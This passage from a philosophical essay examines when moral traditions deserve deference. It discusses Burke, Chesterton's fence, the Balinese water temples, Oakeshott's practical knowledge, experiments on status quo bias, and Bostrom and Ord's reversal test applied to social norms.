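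Sunstein replies that most people who follow a tradition do not follow it mechanically, and would drop it if it were evidently silly or harmful. He adds that cascades are fragile, since people stop buying a cure for the common cold once they learn that it does not work. But he admits that fear for their reputations can keep people in line, as it did with duelling, and that they may never get a clear signal that a practice is bad. People often get no such signal about moral norms. A man who is miserable while nursing his father can't easily tell whether the norm is wrong or he is just tired. So if people kept to a norm, this shows only that most of them found it bearable or did not dare to say otherwise, which is much less than Burke's image of the bank suggests.

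Many people also had no say in the traditions they followed. Sunstein observes that a tradition imposed on people does not reflect their judgment, citing slavery and legal discrimination against women. If fathers and sons decided that daughters should do the nursing, the daughters' obedience does not show that they agreed. Excluding the daughters not only reduces the number of judgments but also removes those of the people who knew most about the norm's burdens. The men whose judgments counted had a common interest in keeping the norm, so they would tend to err in the same direction.

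Vermeule makes a related point about lawyers, whose shared training may give them the same biases. In an example he takes from a 1992 article by Krishna Ladha, three experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time can still be wrong as a group. Adding two people who are right only 30 per cent of the time, but who tend to be right when the experts are wrong, can make the majority of the five right every time. A tradition may therefore lose accuracy by silencing its dissenters, even if they are usually mistaken.

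People today also know more than their ancestors did. Vermeule takes this objection from the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and Blaise Pascal. Our ancestors lived when the world was younger and had not seen how their choices would turn out, though we picture them as old and wise. Bentham, whom Sunstein quotes in *Burkean Minimalism*, called their wisdom "the wisdom of the cradle". Better information can make up for smaller numbers. Twenty-five independent people who are each right 60 per cent of the time will reach the right answer by majority vote about as often as 101 who are each right 55 per cent of the time.

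Conservatives can answer with the sceptical argument, since no one has yet seen how a replacement will work. They can also cite Vermeule's concession that the framers of a constitution may be less biased than later generations because they cannot foresee which rules will benefit them. Our ancestors likewise had no stake in today's disputes, although they did have interests in the disputes of their own time.

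Earlier generations may also have been judging a different question. Sunstein imagines a country that has always let couples have as many children as they like and then, in 2050, sets a limit of four because of overpopulation or a new disease. Earlier generations approved of the freedom in their own circumstances, but they never considered whether a limit would be right under the new ones. Changed conditions make pooled judgment weaker evidence, just as they weaken the evidence from a tradition's survival.

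Burke compares one person's reason with the accumulated reason of the ages. Vermeule thinks this is usually the wrong comparison, because the alternative to following past judges is normally to follow a legislature, which also contains many minds and has newer information. He uses Condorcet's reasoning to argue that courts will often do best to defer to the legislature. For a moral norm, the counterpart to the legislature is a large public that has argued about a change and come to accept it. Burke's argument is a reasonable warning to a lone theorist, but it has much less force against a change that such a public has accepted.

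But the agreement of those millions counts for much only if they thought for themselves. If they changed their minds within a few years, many of them probably followed friends, celebrities or the apparent trend, and the formula for effective numbers applies to them as much as to their ancestors. This gives pooling a modest connection to moral stability. Slower change gives people more time to see the results and form their own opinions, so their eventual agreement is stronger evidence, whether it favours the old norm or the new one.

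### Norms that people challenged and kept

Sunstein concedes that his objections do not apply to some practices, because people accepted them freely, without a shared bias, and after judging for themselves. The most likely examples are norms that people repeatedly challenged and decided to keep. A serious challenge interrupts the copying because critics state the case against the norm, defenders have to answer it, and a few people usually try living differently, so their neighbours can see what happens. The number of times a society reconsidered a norm is therefore a more useful measure than the norm's age or how many people obeyed it.

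Suppose a norm faced five serious challenges in different centuries, and people kept it every time. If each decision was independent and had a 0.65 probability of being right, then even starting odds that the norm is sound become (0.65/0.35)^5, or about 22 to 1, which is a probability of 0.96. At 0.55 per decision, the probability is only 0.73. If people rejected the norm on two of the five occasions and later restored it, those two decisions cancel two of the others, and at 0.65 per decision the probability falls to 0.65. Five centuries in which nobody questioned the norm would add very little support under this argument.

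Decisions to keep a norm count in its favour only if they could have gone the other way. If a norm survived because the authorities jailed its critics, its survival reflects force rather than judgment. Many norms also survive a challenge by changing. If critics objected that daughters did all the nursing of their parents, and families responded by dividing it among all the children, the outcome supports a duty to care for parents but not the old division of labour. Someone who cites such a history in support of the original rule is counting people who rejected part of it as its supporters.

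Agreement on a norm between societies that had little contact is stronger evidence for it than agreement within one society, since separate societies share fewer teachers and texts. It still isn't proof, because many societies accepted slavery, and slaveholders in different parts of the world had similar reasons to approve of it. An advocate of pooling needs to know who took part in each decision, and especially whether the people burdened by the norm were included.

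Even a tradition's good record does not settle how much anyone should defer to it. In the published version of *Due Process Traditionalism*, Sunstein (2008) says that the case for relying on tradition depends both on how good the traditions are and on how badly judges would do without them. A critic of a moral norm is in a similar position, but she can sometimes learn from the arguments in past disputes as well as from how many people took each side. Earlier decisions do not answer an objection that nobody had raised, but if somebody did raise hers, she can look up the reply and judge whether it was any good.

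## Chesterton's fence and norms whose reasons nobody can state

A critic of a norm may find no record of past disputes about it, and then has to work out for herself what it is for. The best-known advice on this comes from G. K. Chesterton (1874–1936), an English journalist and novelist who converted to Catholicism. In *The Thing*, a book of essays from 1929, he imagines a fence across a road. One reformer sees no use in it and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent one tells him to go away and think, and says he may be allowed to destroy the fence once he can say what it is for. Writers now call the principle that nobody should remove a rule before finding out why people made it Chesterton's fence.

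Chesterton argues that people almost always build fences deliberately, so whoever built one must have thought it would benefit somebody. Until a reformer knows the builder's reason, he can't judge whether it was a good one. If the fence looks completely pointless to him, he has more likely missed its purpose than discovered that his ancestors were foolish.

Chesterton allows a reformer who knows the fence's history to remove it if he concludes that it had a bad purpose, that its purpose has since become bad, or that it no longer serves its purpose. Chesterton thinks Joan of Arc was especially justified in not wearing a skirt because she knew why women wore them. He says a duchess who wants to play leapfrog should work out which principle or prejudice she is violating before she plays. The inquiry may also help the reformer's case, because the fence only had to seem good for *somebody*. He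 may learn that a landowner put it up to keep his poorer neighbours off the common. Campaigners for a wider franchise in Britain between 1832 and 1928 easily met Chesterton's demand, because both sides had argued for decades about why the law kept so many people from voting.

### The chapter on family life

The passage opens a chapter called "The Drift from Domesticity", and the fence Chesterton means is the family. He complains that modern novelists defend the freedom of the young from their elders without asking what becomes of the opposite obligation. If a son owes his father nothing, why should the father have fed and housed him for fifteen years? If a clever young woman need not put up with her tedious grandmother, why did the grandmother put up with her before she was clever? On this view, the duty to care for ageing parents is half of a lifelong exchange. It looks like a one-sided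 burden to anyone who considers it only once the parents are old, because the children received their share years earlier.

Chesterton also argues that families do necessary work out of affection, and that a state could replace them only with an endless supply of salaried officials. He underestimated how much of this work paid staff could do, as nurseries and care homes have since shown. He then calls all attempts to alter the household "mere talk and tomfoolery", which goes far beyond what the fence argument supports. A reader can agree that people should find out what the family does before changing it, investigate, and still disagree with him.

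### A procedure, and when to stop

Chesterton's remarks suggest a procedure for the inquiry, though he did not explain how to conduct it. In a hypothetical village, the custom is that the youngest daughter stays unmarried while her parents live so that she can look after them. A reformer who wants to end the custom would first investigate its origin. She might learn from wills and old letters that it dates from a time when farms were too small to support two households and nobody had a pension. She would then list what the custom does now, which may be quite different. It keeps somebody in the house at night, lets the brothers work abroad, and spares the family a quarrel over who should stay.

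Next she would ask which of these things people still need. Old people still fall at night, but the farms have gone and the state pays a pension. For each remaining need she would look for a substitute, such as a rota among the children or a paid carer, and check that families could afford it and would use it. She would decide only after that, by weighing what the substitutes fail to replace against what the daughters lose.

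An opponent could drag this out for ever, because there is always another archive to search. The reformer therefore needs a stopping rule: she should go on inquiring only while the expected harm avoided exceeds the cost of delay. Let *h* be the probability that the custom has an important function she has not found, and *d* the probability that another month's work would reveal it if it exists. Let *L* be the net harm of abolishing a custom that has such a function, and *C* the cost of one more month, including what the custom does to the people who live under it. Another month is worth spending while

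h × d × L > C.

Each month without a discovery lowers *h*, because any existing function might well have been found by then. Suppose *h* starts at 0.30, *d* is 0.25, and *L* is 1,000 units of harm.

| Months without a discovery | Probability of a hidden function | Expected harm avoided by one more month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 75 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 61 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 49 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 38 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 30 |

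If each month of delay does 35 units of harm, the reformer should stop her research after four months and act on what she knows. If it does 100, she should not begin the research. These figures are invented, and nobody will ever have exact ones, but the formula makes it clear that waiting for more research does harm. The people who demand more research are often not the ones harmed by the delay. A brother working abroad may want the village to study the matter for another ten years, while his sister might have married in those years. For people living in slavery, each month of delay did so much harm that hardly any hidden function could have justified it, and the purposes of slavery were well known anyway.

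### The Balinese water temples

Reformers removed a fence of this kind on the Indonesian island of Bali in the 1970s, and researchers have studied the results closely. Balinese farmers grow rice on terraces irrigated from rivers. They belong to *subaks*, associations of roughly a hundred farmers who share a water source. The subaks belong to the congregations of water temples, which honour agricultural deities and the Goddess of the Lake. At one temple on the Petanu river, representatives of ten subaks meet once a year to choose a cropping pattern.

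The farmers have to balance two dangers, which Galesic describes in *Evolving Centralized Institutions from the Bottom Up*, her introduction to the best-known paper on the subject. If everyone plants at once, there may not be enough water, especially for those farthest from the source. If they stagger their planting, pests can always move on to a newly planted field. But when neighbours plant together, they also harvest together, and most of the pests starve while the fields lie empty. According to *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004), pests destroy around 1 per cent of the crop when farmers synchronise their harvests and more than 50 per cent when they crop continually.

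In the early 1970s the government, on the advice of consultants from the Asian Development Bank, promoted new high-yielding varieties of rice and required farmers by law to grow two or three crops of them a year. By 1977, farmers had abandoned the temples' schedules to plant the new rice on 70 per cent of the terraces in south-central Bali. District offices soon reported "chaos in the water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations".

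*Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge* (Ludwig and Poliseli, 2018) reports that an insect, the brown planthopper, attacked the rice variety IR-8, so Balinese farmers switched to IR-36, which resisted it. IR-36 succumbed to the tungro virus, and farmers adopted PB-50, which a fungal disease then attacked. Harvests fell sharply between 1982 and 1985, and in some areas pests destroyed almost the whole crop. Balinese farmers remember the period as *poso*, a time of hunger and failed harvests.

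Until then, official reports had mentioned the temples only as a "rice cult". The American anthropologist J. Stephen Lansing, who had lived on Bali in 1971, thought officials were ignoring people who could have helped them. In an interview for Hinduism Today's *Bali's Water Temples Rescued by Computers* (1989), he said nobody was taking the concerns of farmers and priests seriously. He brought in the ecologist James Kremer to describe the temples' practices in a form officials would not simply dismiss. According to *SBE Nuggets*, an account by the US National Science Foundation, which paid for the research, Lansing had already told development officials that the rituals were a successful system of ecological management, but the officials had carried on with their plan.

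Lansing and Kremer's 1993 computer model covers 172 subaks on two rivers and includes rainfall, river flow, rice growth and the spread of pests. At the end of each simulated year, every subak compares its harvest with those of its four closest neighbours and copies the cropping pattern of the best. Within ten simulated years, the subaks settle into a stable pattern close to the one the temples actually maintained. The model's predicted yields had a correlation of about 0.90 with actual yields from two harvests in 1989.

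They also used the model to try out other schedules. Ludwig and Poliseli report that water shortages were worst when all 172 subaks followed a single schedule, and pest damage was worst when each followed its own. The temples had in fact grouped the subaks into fourteen schedules, which kept both problems small. By the mid-1980s officials had slowly begun to see the temples' importance, and the government later supported their role in controlling pests.

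Upstream farmers can take what water they like, yet they keep to a common planting timetable that nobody forced on them. Lansing and Miller explain this with a simple game between an upstream farmer and a downstream one, each of whom can harvest at most 1 unit. If they plant at the same time, the downstream farmer loses part of his crop for lack of water. If they plant at different times, pests damage both crops. Suppose the loss from lack of water is 0.2 and the loss from pests is 0.3. Planting together then yields 1 for the upstream farmer and 0.8 for the downstream farmer, while planting apart yields 0.7 each. Both farmers want to plant together and need only a way to agree on the date, which a temple can set without any power to punish.

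Now suppose the losses are reversed, 0.3 from lack of water and 0.2 from pests. The downstream farmer prefers to plant apart, because he gets 0.8 instead of 0.7, although planting together would produce more rice in total. The upstream farmer can offer to pass on enough water that each of them loses 0.15, leaving both with 0.85. In a 1998 survey of 150 farmers, upstream subaks worried more about pests and downstream subaks more about water, as we would expect from the game.

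Better seed does not weaken these incentives, because multiplying every harvest by the same amount does not change the farmers' choices. Lansing and Miller add that high-yielding varieties tend to be more vulnerable to pests, so the farmers probably needed a common timetable more than before. The government could perhaps have introduced the new rice and left the planting dates to the temples. Farmers would then have planted fewer crops a year but also lost fewer.

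### Disputes about the Balinese case

Several specialists on Bali reject parts of this account. *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper* (Hauser-Schäublin 2012) sets out their objections, including her own. The anthropologist Andrew Vayda accused Lansing of confirmation bias, saying he had excluded other explanations of the pest outbreaks from the beginning. Vayda also argued that the two insects that did the most damage after the Green Revolution had been much less of a threat before it, which makes it less likely that the temples' purpose was to control them.

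The history alone cannot settle this, because the government changed so much at once. Farmers began to use new seed, fertiliser and pesticide in the same years that they gave up the temples' schedules, and pesticides kill the insects that eat pests as well as the pests themselves. The field measurements of pest losses are better evidence, since they compare ways of farming directly. The model is less robust than its good fit suggests. *Coordination in irrigation systems* (2006), a reanalysis, found that whether the simulated subaks coordinate depends on how the pests behave and on how the modellers assume the subaks make decisions.

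Hauser-Schäublin and the historian Henk Schulte Nordholt also dispute Lansing's claim that farmers ran the system without their lords. Schulte Nordholt finds that ruling dynasties helped manage irrigation, and Hauser-Schäublin describes lords competing for supremacy at the main temple. She also doubts that the subak was organised the same way for nine hundred years. Lansing and his critics could each be partly right, perhaps about different kingdoms or periods.

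This quarrel shows why a reformer needs to investigate what a norm does now separately from how it began. An official who discovered that a temple had once served a lord's ambitions might have closed it as a relic of feudalism, and the closure would still have let pests spread. The case for caution on Bali thus depends mainly on how synchronised planting affects pests, and fairly little on who first organised it.

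Bali is also a famous case because the reform went wrong. Researchers rarely study cases where people drop a custom they don't understand and little happens. Bali shows that dropping such a custom can be disastrous, but not how often it is.

### When nobody put the fence there

Chesterton's argument starts from the fact that people build fences for a reason. But according to the theory of cultural selection, many norms developed without anyone designing them. If so, a reformer who looks for the reason someone created such a norm will find nothing or something irrelevant.

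Later work on Bali shows how this could happen. In *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (2017), Lansing, Thurner and colleagues simulated 10,000 farms on a square grid. Each farmer began with one of four irrigation schedules at random, and after every harvest copied whichever of his nearest neighbours had done best. After ten harvests, or about five years, farms with the same schedule had formed irregular patches, and average harvests were close to their maximum. When the researchers balanced the threats from pests and water shortage, the patch sizes closely matched those in satellite images of real terraces in six regions of Bali.

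The simulated farmers know nothing about insects, have no plan for the valley, and look only at neighboring fields. Lansing told the Santa Fe Institute that in the earlier simulations it was "almost impossible not to grow" a network of water temples, which is hard to reconcile with the 2006 reanalysis. A simulation's resemblance to a photograph also doesn't prove how the real pattern arose. Still, the simulation shows that a valuable arrangement can arise without anyone ever having known why it is valuable.

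A defender of Chesterton's principle can have the reformer ask what a norm does now and what would happen if people stopped following it, since the search for its origin may tell her little. But this version of the argument is weaker. Chesterton could infer from a fence's existence that somebody had seen a point in it. A norm that developed without anyone designing it may never have had a point, so its defender needs some evidence that it has survived because of good effects.

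### Oakeshott's two kinds of knowledge

People who follow a valuable norm may be unable to say why it is valuable. Sometimes they cannot see how it produces its benefits, a problem known as causal opacity. Michael Oakeshott (1901–90) described another reason in his essay *Rationalism in Politics*. He distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules and learn from a book, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use. A rationalist, in his sense, believes that all knowledge is technical, and so concludes that a custom has no reasons behind it if nobody can state good ones.

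Oakeshott's cook needs both technical and practical knowledge. Burns points out that anyone can learn from a recipe, or work out from the physics of pasta, that it will be overdone after ten minutes in the pan. The rest of a good cook's skill is practical, and she may not notice that she is using it. Oakeshott thought that a cookery book is only a summary of what somebody already knew how to do, so a person who reads it and finds it thin has not yet learned anything about the cooking.

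The Balinese planting meetings may be a real example of practical knowledge. Lansing and Miller describe videotapes of monthly meetings at which the heads of fourteen subaks discussed shared business. Upstream heads were more willing to synchronise planting when they feared a pest invasion. The subaks synchronised more in years with many pests and split into more separate schedules in years of light rain. An official who asked for the rule and wrote down one year's timetable would have lost the ability to adjust it, which was probably the most useful part.

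But the farmers could explain part of the system. Ludwig and Poliseli argue that they understood how the temples controlled pests, and Lansing and Miller mention that traditional Balinese manuscripts discuss rice pests. Many farmers could have told an official why neighbours should leave their fields empty at the same time, though probably none could have said why fourteen schedules suited 172 subaks. A reformer should ask the people who follow a norm about its reasons before deciding that nobody can state them.

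Oakeshott's distinction also has a limit that traditionalists tend to overlook, which is that skill in a practice is not a reason to have it. A duellist knew more than he could say about handling a pistol, and a woman who bound her daughter's feet had learned how by watching her own mother. Both had the kind of practical knowledge Oakeshott describes. A daughter's skill in nursing her father may well die out if the custom does, but that matters only if somebody needs the skill.

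### Whether hidden reasons protect bad norms

A critic of tradition can fairly object that this way of arguing protects bad norms. If defenders say that a practice contains wisdom that cannot be put into words, nobody can refute them as they could refute stated reasons, and the followers of any norm can say the same. A landlord in a caste society could have truthfully told the people who cleaned his drains that they did not understand the whole system, because nobody understood it.

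The stopping rule does not solve the problem when a norm's function is very hard to discover. Suppose each month of inquiry has only a 0.02 chance of revealing the function, instead of the 0.25 in the earlier example. After four months without a discovery, the probability of a hidden function has dropped only from 0.30 to 0.28. But the first month of inquiry gains only 6 units in avoided harm and loses 35, so by the rule the reformer should never have started. Telling her to find the reasons first is useless advice here, because if she follows it literally, she will never change anything. She has to decide without knowing whether the norm has a hidden function, so who bears the burden of proof matters a great deal.

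The best reply is that even if nobody can explain a norm's benefit, somebody should be able to observe it. The Balinese, for example, did not need a theory of pests to see that harvests failed after they gave up the temples' schedules. So even if a defender cannot say how a norm works, it is fair to ask her who would be worse off without it, in what way, and how soon the loss would show. She can answer by comparing families or villages that have dropped the norm with those that kept it. If she cannot name a loss that anyone could ever detect, she has given the critic no reason to hesitate before abandoning the norm.

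This reply also allows evidence from people who live under the norm. If a daughter says she lost a marriage because of the custom, she is reporting one of its effects, and her report counts even if she doesn't know what else the custom does. Hidden benefits may make her report incomplete, but they don't invalidate it. Chesterton's own text supports this, since he allowed that a purpose may turn out to be bad.

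The reply works less well where everyone follows the norm, because there is nobody to compare, or where the loss would take a generation to appear. A defender of the youngest daughter's duty may predict that without it families will drift apart within forty years. People could eventually check that prediction, but not in time to help a daughter who is thirty now.

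## Status quo bias and the burden of proof

If nobody can find out in time what a norm does, whether people keep it often depends on who has to prove their case. Conservatives usually say that the reformer does. Their critics suspect that this principle comes from status quo bias, an unjustified preference for an option because it is the existing one. The dispute is hard to settle partly because people use "burden of proof" for three different demands.

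### Three burdens of proof

Placing the burden of proof on a moral reformer can mean several things. It can mean that she must make her case first, by saying what is wrong with a norm and what should replace it. It can also mean that the norm stays unless the case for changing it is stronger than the case for keeping it. The most severe version requires her to meet a higher standard of evidence, so that the norm stays even if the change would probably be an improvement.

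Suppose a reformer asks a village to end the custom that keeps its youngest daughters unmarried. The evidence gives a probability of 0.6 that the village would be better off without the custom, and a success would do as much good as a failure would do harm. If the burden of proof only requires the reformer to present her evidence first, or only means that she loses ties, the village should end the custom. If she has to show a probability of 0.8, the village should keep it. If the village applied the 0.8 standard to ten such proposals, it would avoid about four mistakes and miss about six improvements.

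It is reasonable to ask reformers to make their case first, because any norm has endless possible alternatives and nobody could prepare a defence against them all. Once they have made it, the norm's defenders owe them a reply. It is also reasonable to keep the norm when the arguments on each side are equally strong, since change takes effort and a change with no expected benefit isn't worth that effort. But evidence rarely balances exactly. People often say the arguments are tied when they mean they don't know what to think, and the rule about ties then protects far more norms than it should.

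The higher standard needs a separate justification. For example, failed reforms might do more harm than successful ones do good, or be harder to undo. Conservatives also point to the norm's long record, but that record is evidence about whether the norm is good, so it should already have affected the estimate of 0.6. Someone who lowers the estimate because the norm is old, and then demands stronger evidence for the same reason, counts its age twice.

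### Experiments on preferring what exists

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. Some students saw a neutral version of each question, and others saw a version that described one option as the existing arrangement. One question asked how a highway commission should divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. In the neutral version with four options, 18 per cent of students chose to spend 70 per cent of the money on cars. When the question described that as the existing split, 52 per cent chose it.

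Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results of all such questions in an equation:

share choosing an option as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × share choosing it in the neutral version.

If two options are equally popular, the one that is the status quo wins by about 59 per cent to 41. An option that only 10 per cent of people would choose when no option is the status quo rises to about 25 per cent when it becomes the status quo, while one that 80 per cent would choose rises only to about 83. If people treat norms the same way, the bias adds the most support for the norms that the fewest people would choose afresh.

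In another question, students played a water commissioner who had to divide scarce water between a town and its farmers, and could give the town any amount. They knew what the previous commissioner had done. When the predecessor had given the town 100,000 acre-feet, the students gave it 153,000 on average. When the predecessor had given it 300,000, they gave it 200,000 on average. The students' averages therefore differed by 47,000 acre-feet, about a quarter of the difference between the two precedents. Some of this influence may have been reasonable, since a previous commissioner might have known something the students did not.

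Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a real case in which the West German government had to move a small town to make way for a mine. Government specialists suggested scores of layouts for the new town, and the townspeople chose one very like the winding streets they already had. Samuelson and Zeckhauser see this as bias, because a layout that grew up over centuries was probably inefficient for modern life. But the townspeople may have known which routes and neighbours they wanted to keep.

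Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 American participants. They found good support for the bias in the questions about a public safety budget, an investment and a choice of college jobs, but little or none in the question about a new car's colour. They suggest this is because changing the colour cost nothing and carried no risk, and most people know which colours they like. The bias was strongest in the budget question, perhaps because participants assumed that many people had already scrutinised the budget. If so, they were reasoning much as the knowledge argument recommends. The experiments could not test these explanations, and Xiao and colleagues advise caution about calling the bias pervasive.

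Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, studied how real electricity customers in California valued a reliable supply. The customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including the service they already had. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) reports that 60.2 per cent of those with reliable service preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent preferred the other group's unreliable service at rates 30 per cent lower. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it, and only 5.8 per cent preferred the reliable service at rates 30 per cent higher.

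The two groups differed little in income or electricity use, so their needs are unlikely to explain the result. Kahneman and colleagues admit, however, that customers with frequent power cuts may have learned to cope with them. A household that has bought lamps and a gas cooker has less to gain from a better supply. Families who have arranged their lives around a norm have a similar reason to keep it, but their contentment is then poor evidence that the norm is better than one they have never lived under.

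The psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall have argued that people treat existence itself as a sign of quality. According to the abstract quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Status Quo Institution Bias*, people rated an existing state of affairs above an alternative, and found a shape more attractive the more common they believed it to be. Age has a similar effect. In studies described in the University of Arkansas' *Longer is Better?*, participants thought better of acupuncture the longer they believed it had existed. This could be a sensible inference, since people might have given up a treatment that did not work, but participants also found a painting more pleasing, and an oak tree more beautiful, if they thought it was older.

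People may also see fairly recent things as long established. Smiley and Fisher (2022) found that people judged an unfamiliar technology more favourably if they believed it dated from before their birth. If the same is true of norms, a forty-year-old norm will seem well established to a person of thirty, although its age is almost no evidence in its favour.

These judgments may come partly from how people explain what they see. *Perceiving the status quo* (University of Illinois, 2016) reports five experiments, two of them with children aged four to seven. People who explained patterns by the inherent traits of things rather than by their context were more likely to assume the patterns were good. For instance, someone who thinks daughters nurse their parents because women are naturally caring may conclude that daughters ought to do it. Blanchar and Eidelman (2021), in *Implications Of Longevity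 Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality*, found that how strongly people equate longevity with goodness predicts how legitimate they consider social inequality.

People also hold reformers to a higher standard of evidence. In *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024) combined their own experiments, with 535 participants, and found that people demanded more justification for a change than for keeping things as they were. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, fairly large for a psychological experiment. In experiments with 285 participants, people also looked harder for information that scrutinised the alternative to the status quo. Reformers are therefore likely to face a heavy burden of proof even when no conservative has argued for one.

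### The reversal test

These experiments show that people tend to favour what exists, but they cannot show whether a particular defence of a norm is biased. *The Reversal Test*, by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006), proposes a check for this. Many people believe that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, even if it could be done safely. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether it would be good to lower intelligence instead. Most would say no, which commits them to the view that human intelligence is already at just the right level, and Bostrom and Ord ask them to explain why.

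The test applies to any quantity that can go up or down. Someone who thinks an increase would be bad is asked whether a decrease would also be bad. If they say yes, they have to explain why the present level is better than those on either side of it. If they can't give a good explanation, they should suspect status quo bias. The reasoning is that a continuous quantity has many possible values, but only a few are local optima, meaning values from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. The present value is unlikely to be one of those few unless something put it there.

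The strictness of promises is a quantity of this kind. In one town, people accept that a man who has promised to help a neighbour may break the promise if keeping it would cost him more than a day's wages. A reformer proposes lowering the threshold to half a day's wages. A conservative objects that neighbours could no longer rely on one another. The reformer asks whether raising it to two days' wages would be better, and the conservative says no, because people would be afraid to promise anything.

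Both of the conservative's answers are plausible, but together they show only that the best level of strictness lies somewhere between the extremes. Suppose strictness runs from 0, where no promise binds, to 10, where nothing excuses a breach, and a strictness of *s* is worth *s* × (10 − *s*) units a year to the town. The best level is then 5, which is worth 25. If the town is at 4, which is worth 24, the conservative is right to oppose a move to 3, which is worth 21, but wrong to oppose a move to 5. That mistake loses the town only 1 unit a year, because levels close to the best one are nearly as good.

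A person who thinks that promises already bind too loosely passes the test, since she would welcome a change in the opposite direction. Bostrom and Ord say that Michael Sandel, a philosopher who opposes genetic enhancement, may also pass, because he seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like. The test therefore does not count against a reactionary, who wants to go back. It is aimed at people such as the members of the US President's Council on Bioethics, who worried about longer lives and did not want shorter ones, yet denied that the present lifespan was ideal.

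Failing the test is only a reason to suspect bias. The norm may still be good, and if it is not, the test does not show whether it should be stricter or looser.

### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord's second test does suggest a direction. They imagine a poison has entered the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors can offset the damage with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence. Almost everyone would accept the therapy. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this. So greater intelligence seems to be good, and people seem to have had a reason to use the therapy even without the poison.

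The status quo can mean the present level of something or what happens if nobody intervenes, and the example separates the two. Someone who wants to keep intelligence at its present level should want to restore the poison. If they refuse, they seem to care more about leaving things alone than about the present level.

To apply the test to promises, suppose an epidemic upsets so many plans that a town's people get used to breaking their word. The town responds by teaching children to take promises more seriously, which exactly offsets the epidemic's effect. When the epidemic ends, people will keep their promises more strictly than they did before it, unless the town teaches them to be laxer. If teaching that would be silly, there is a case for keeping promises more strictly even in a town that never had an epidemic.

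Testing the case for looser promises requires the opposite example. Suppose a religious revival makes people treat every promise as sacred, and the town offsets this by teaching them to forgive a breach. When the revival fades, people are laxer than they were before it began. If the town would then want to restore the old strictness, the test gives no support to the reformer who wanted to loosen the norm.

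A town might also reasonably want to return to its old level in both stories. Bostrom and Ord's own example is a plan to make everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people's present height, and being taller has no obvious benefit to justify replacing them.

Bostrom and Ord claim that the double reversal test already accounts for the burdens and risks of a change, because a person who declines to restore the poison has weighed them. This is less convincing for norms. By the time the epidemic ends, the town has already taught the stricter rule to a generation of children, so keeping it is easier than introducing it would have been. Bostrom and Ord think it would make little difference if people had got used to the therapy, but familiarity could matter a great deal for a norm, which works only if people know it and expect others to follow it.

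### Good reasons for staying put

Bostrom and Ord accept that a defender of the status quo can sometimes explain why the present position is best, or at least why it isn't worth leaving. One explanation is evolutionary adaptation. For example, the ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to its best value, because natural selection would have removed a worse one. This argument succeeds only if the environment and the trade-offs have stayed the same, evolution has had time to find the best value, and whatever helped people reproduce also makes their lives go well.

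Cultural selection would have to meet similar conditions to justify the present strictness of promises. It may partly explain why people expect each other to keep promises at all. It is much less likely to have set the exact degree of strictness, since a town that excused a few more broken promises than its neighbours would probably have survived. The trade-off has also changed, because someone who has to let a neighbour down can now telephone within minutes, leaving the neighbour time to find somebody else.

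A second explanation is that the transition itself would cause losses. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but the cost of switching might outweigh the benefit. If the town changed its norm, some people would rely on the old rule and others on the new one for years. Moving from a strictness of 4 to 5 gains only 1 unit a year, so if the confusion caused a total loss of 15 units, the town would need fifteen years to make it up. Moving from 2 to 5 gains 9 units a year, so the town would need less than two years. Bostrom and Ord warn that people easily exaggerate such losses, which happen once, while the benefits continue.

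Conservatives most often argue that change is risky. But uncertainty alone does not favour waiting, and Bostrom and Ord accept risk as a reason against a change only if its expected losses are greater than its expected gains. They add that people may find it easier to imagine a change's harms than its benefits.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord's account of the reversal test needs changing and should have been clearer about the burden of proof the test imposes. He also argues that defenders of the status quo can meet that burden in a way Bostrom and Ord did not recognise, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought.

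Both criticisms are important for norms whose benefits are hard to see. Bostrom and Ord ask the defender to explain why the present level is best. But followers of a causally opaque norm will be unable to explain it whether it is good or bad, so their failure to do so is weak evidence of bias. They may still have evidence that the norm works. Suppose a town has one neighbour that is stricter about promises and another that is laxer, and people in both neighbouring towns quarrel more and start fewer businesses together. The town's people then have some reason to keep their current level of strictness, even if nobody knows why it works better. Philosophers such as Jacob Nebel and G. A. Cohen offer a different defence, that people can reasonably favour something because it already exists.

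### Norms that depend on one another

The reversal test requires a single quantity that varies continuously, and Bostrom and Ord say it gives a less definite result for large changes. Many moral disputes do not fit the test. If a reformer wants to let youngest daughters marry, it isn't clear what the opposite change would be. The village could forbid all daughters to marry, require the youngest to marry early, or keep the youngest son at home as well. The reformer's choice among these could determine whether her opponents look biased.

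Even the strictness of promises consists of several norms, which determine what excuses a breach, how much notice a person must give, and what he owes afterwards. These norms also depend on how readily people make promises. The following figures, again invented, show what a town gains each year from four combinations.

| | People promise freely | People promise only when sure |
|---|---|---|
| Promises bind loosely | 6 | 3 |
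| Promises bind strictly | 2 | 8 |

Suppose people in a town promise freely and break their promises fairly often. If promises became strictly binding and nothing else changed, people would be trapped by things they had said lightly. If people only became more careful about promising, they would get fewer promises and still couldn't rely on them. A conservative would be right to oppose either change by itself, but the town would gain from making both together.

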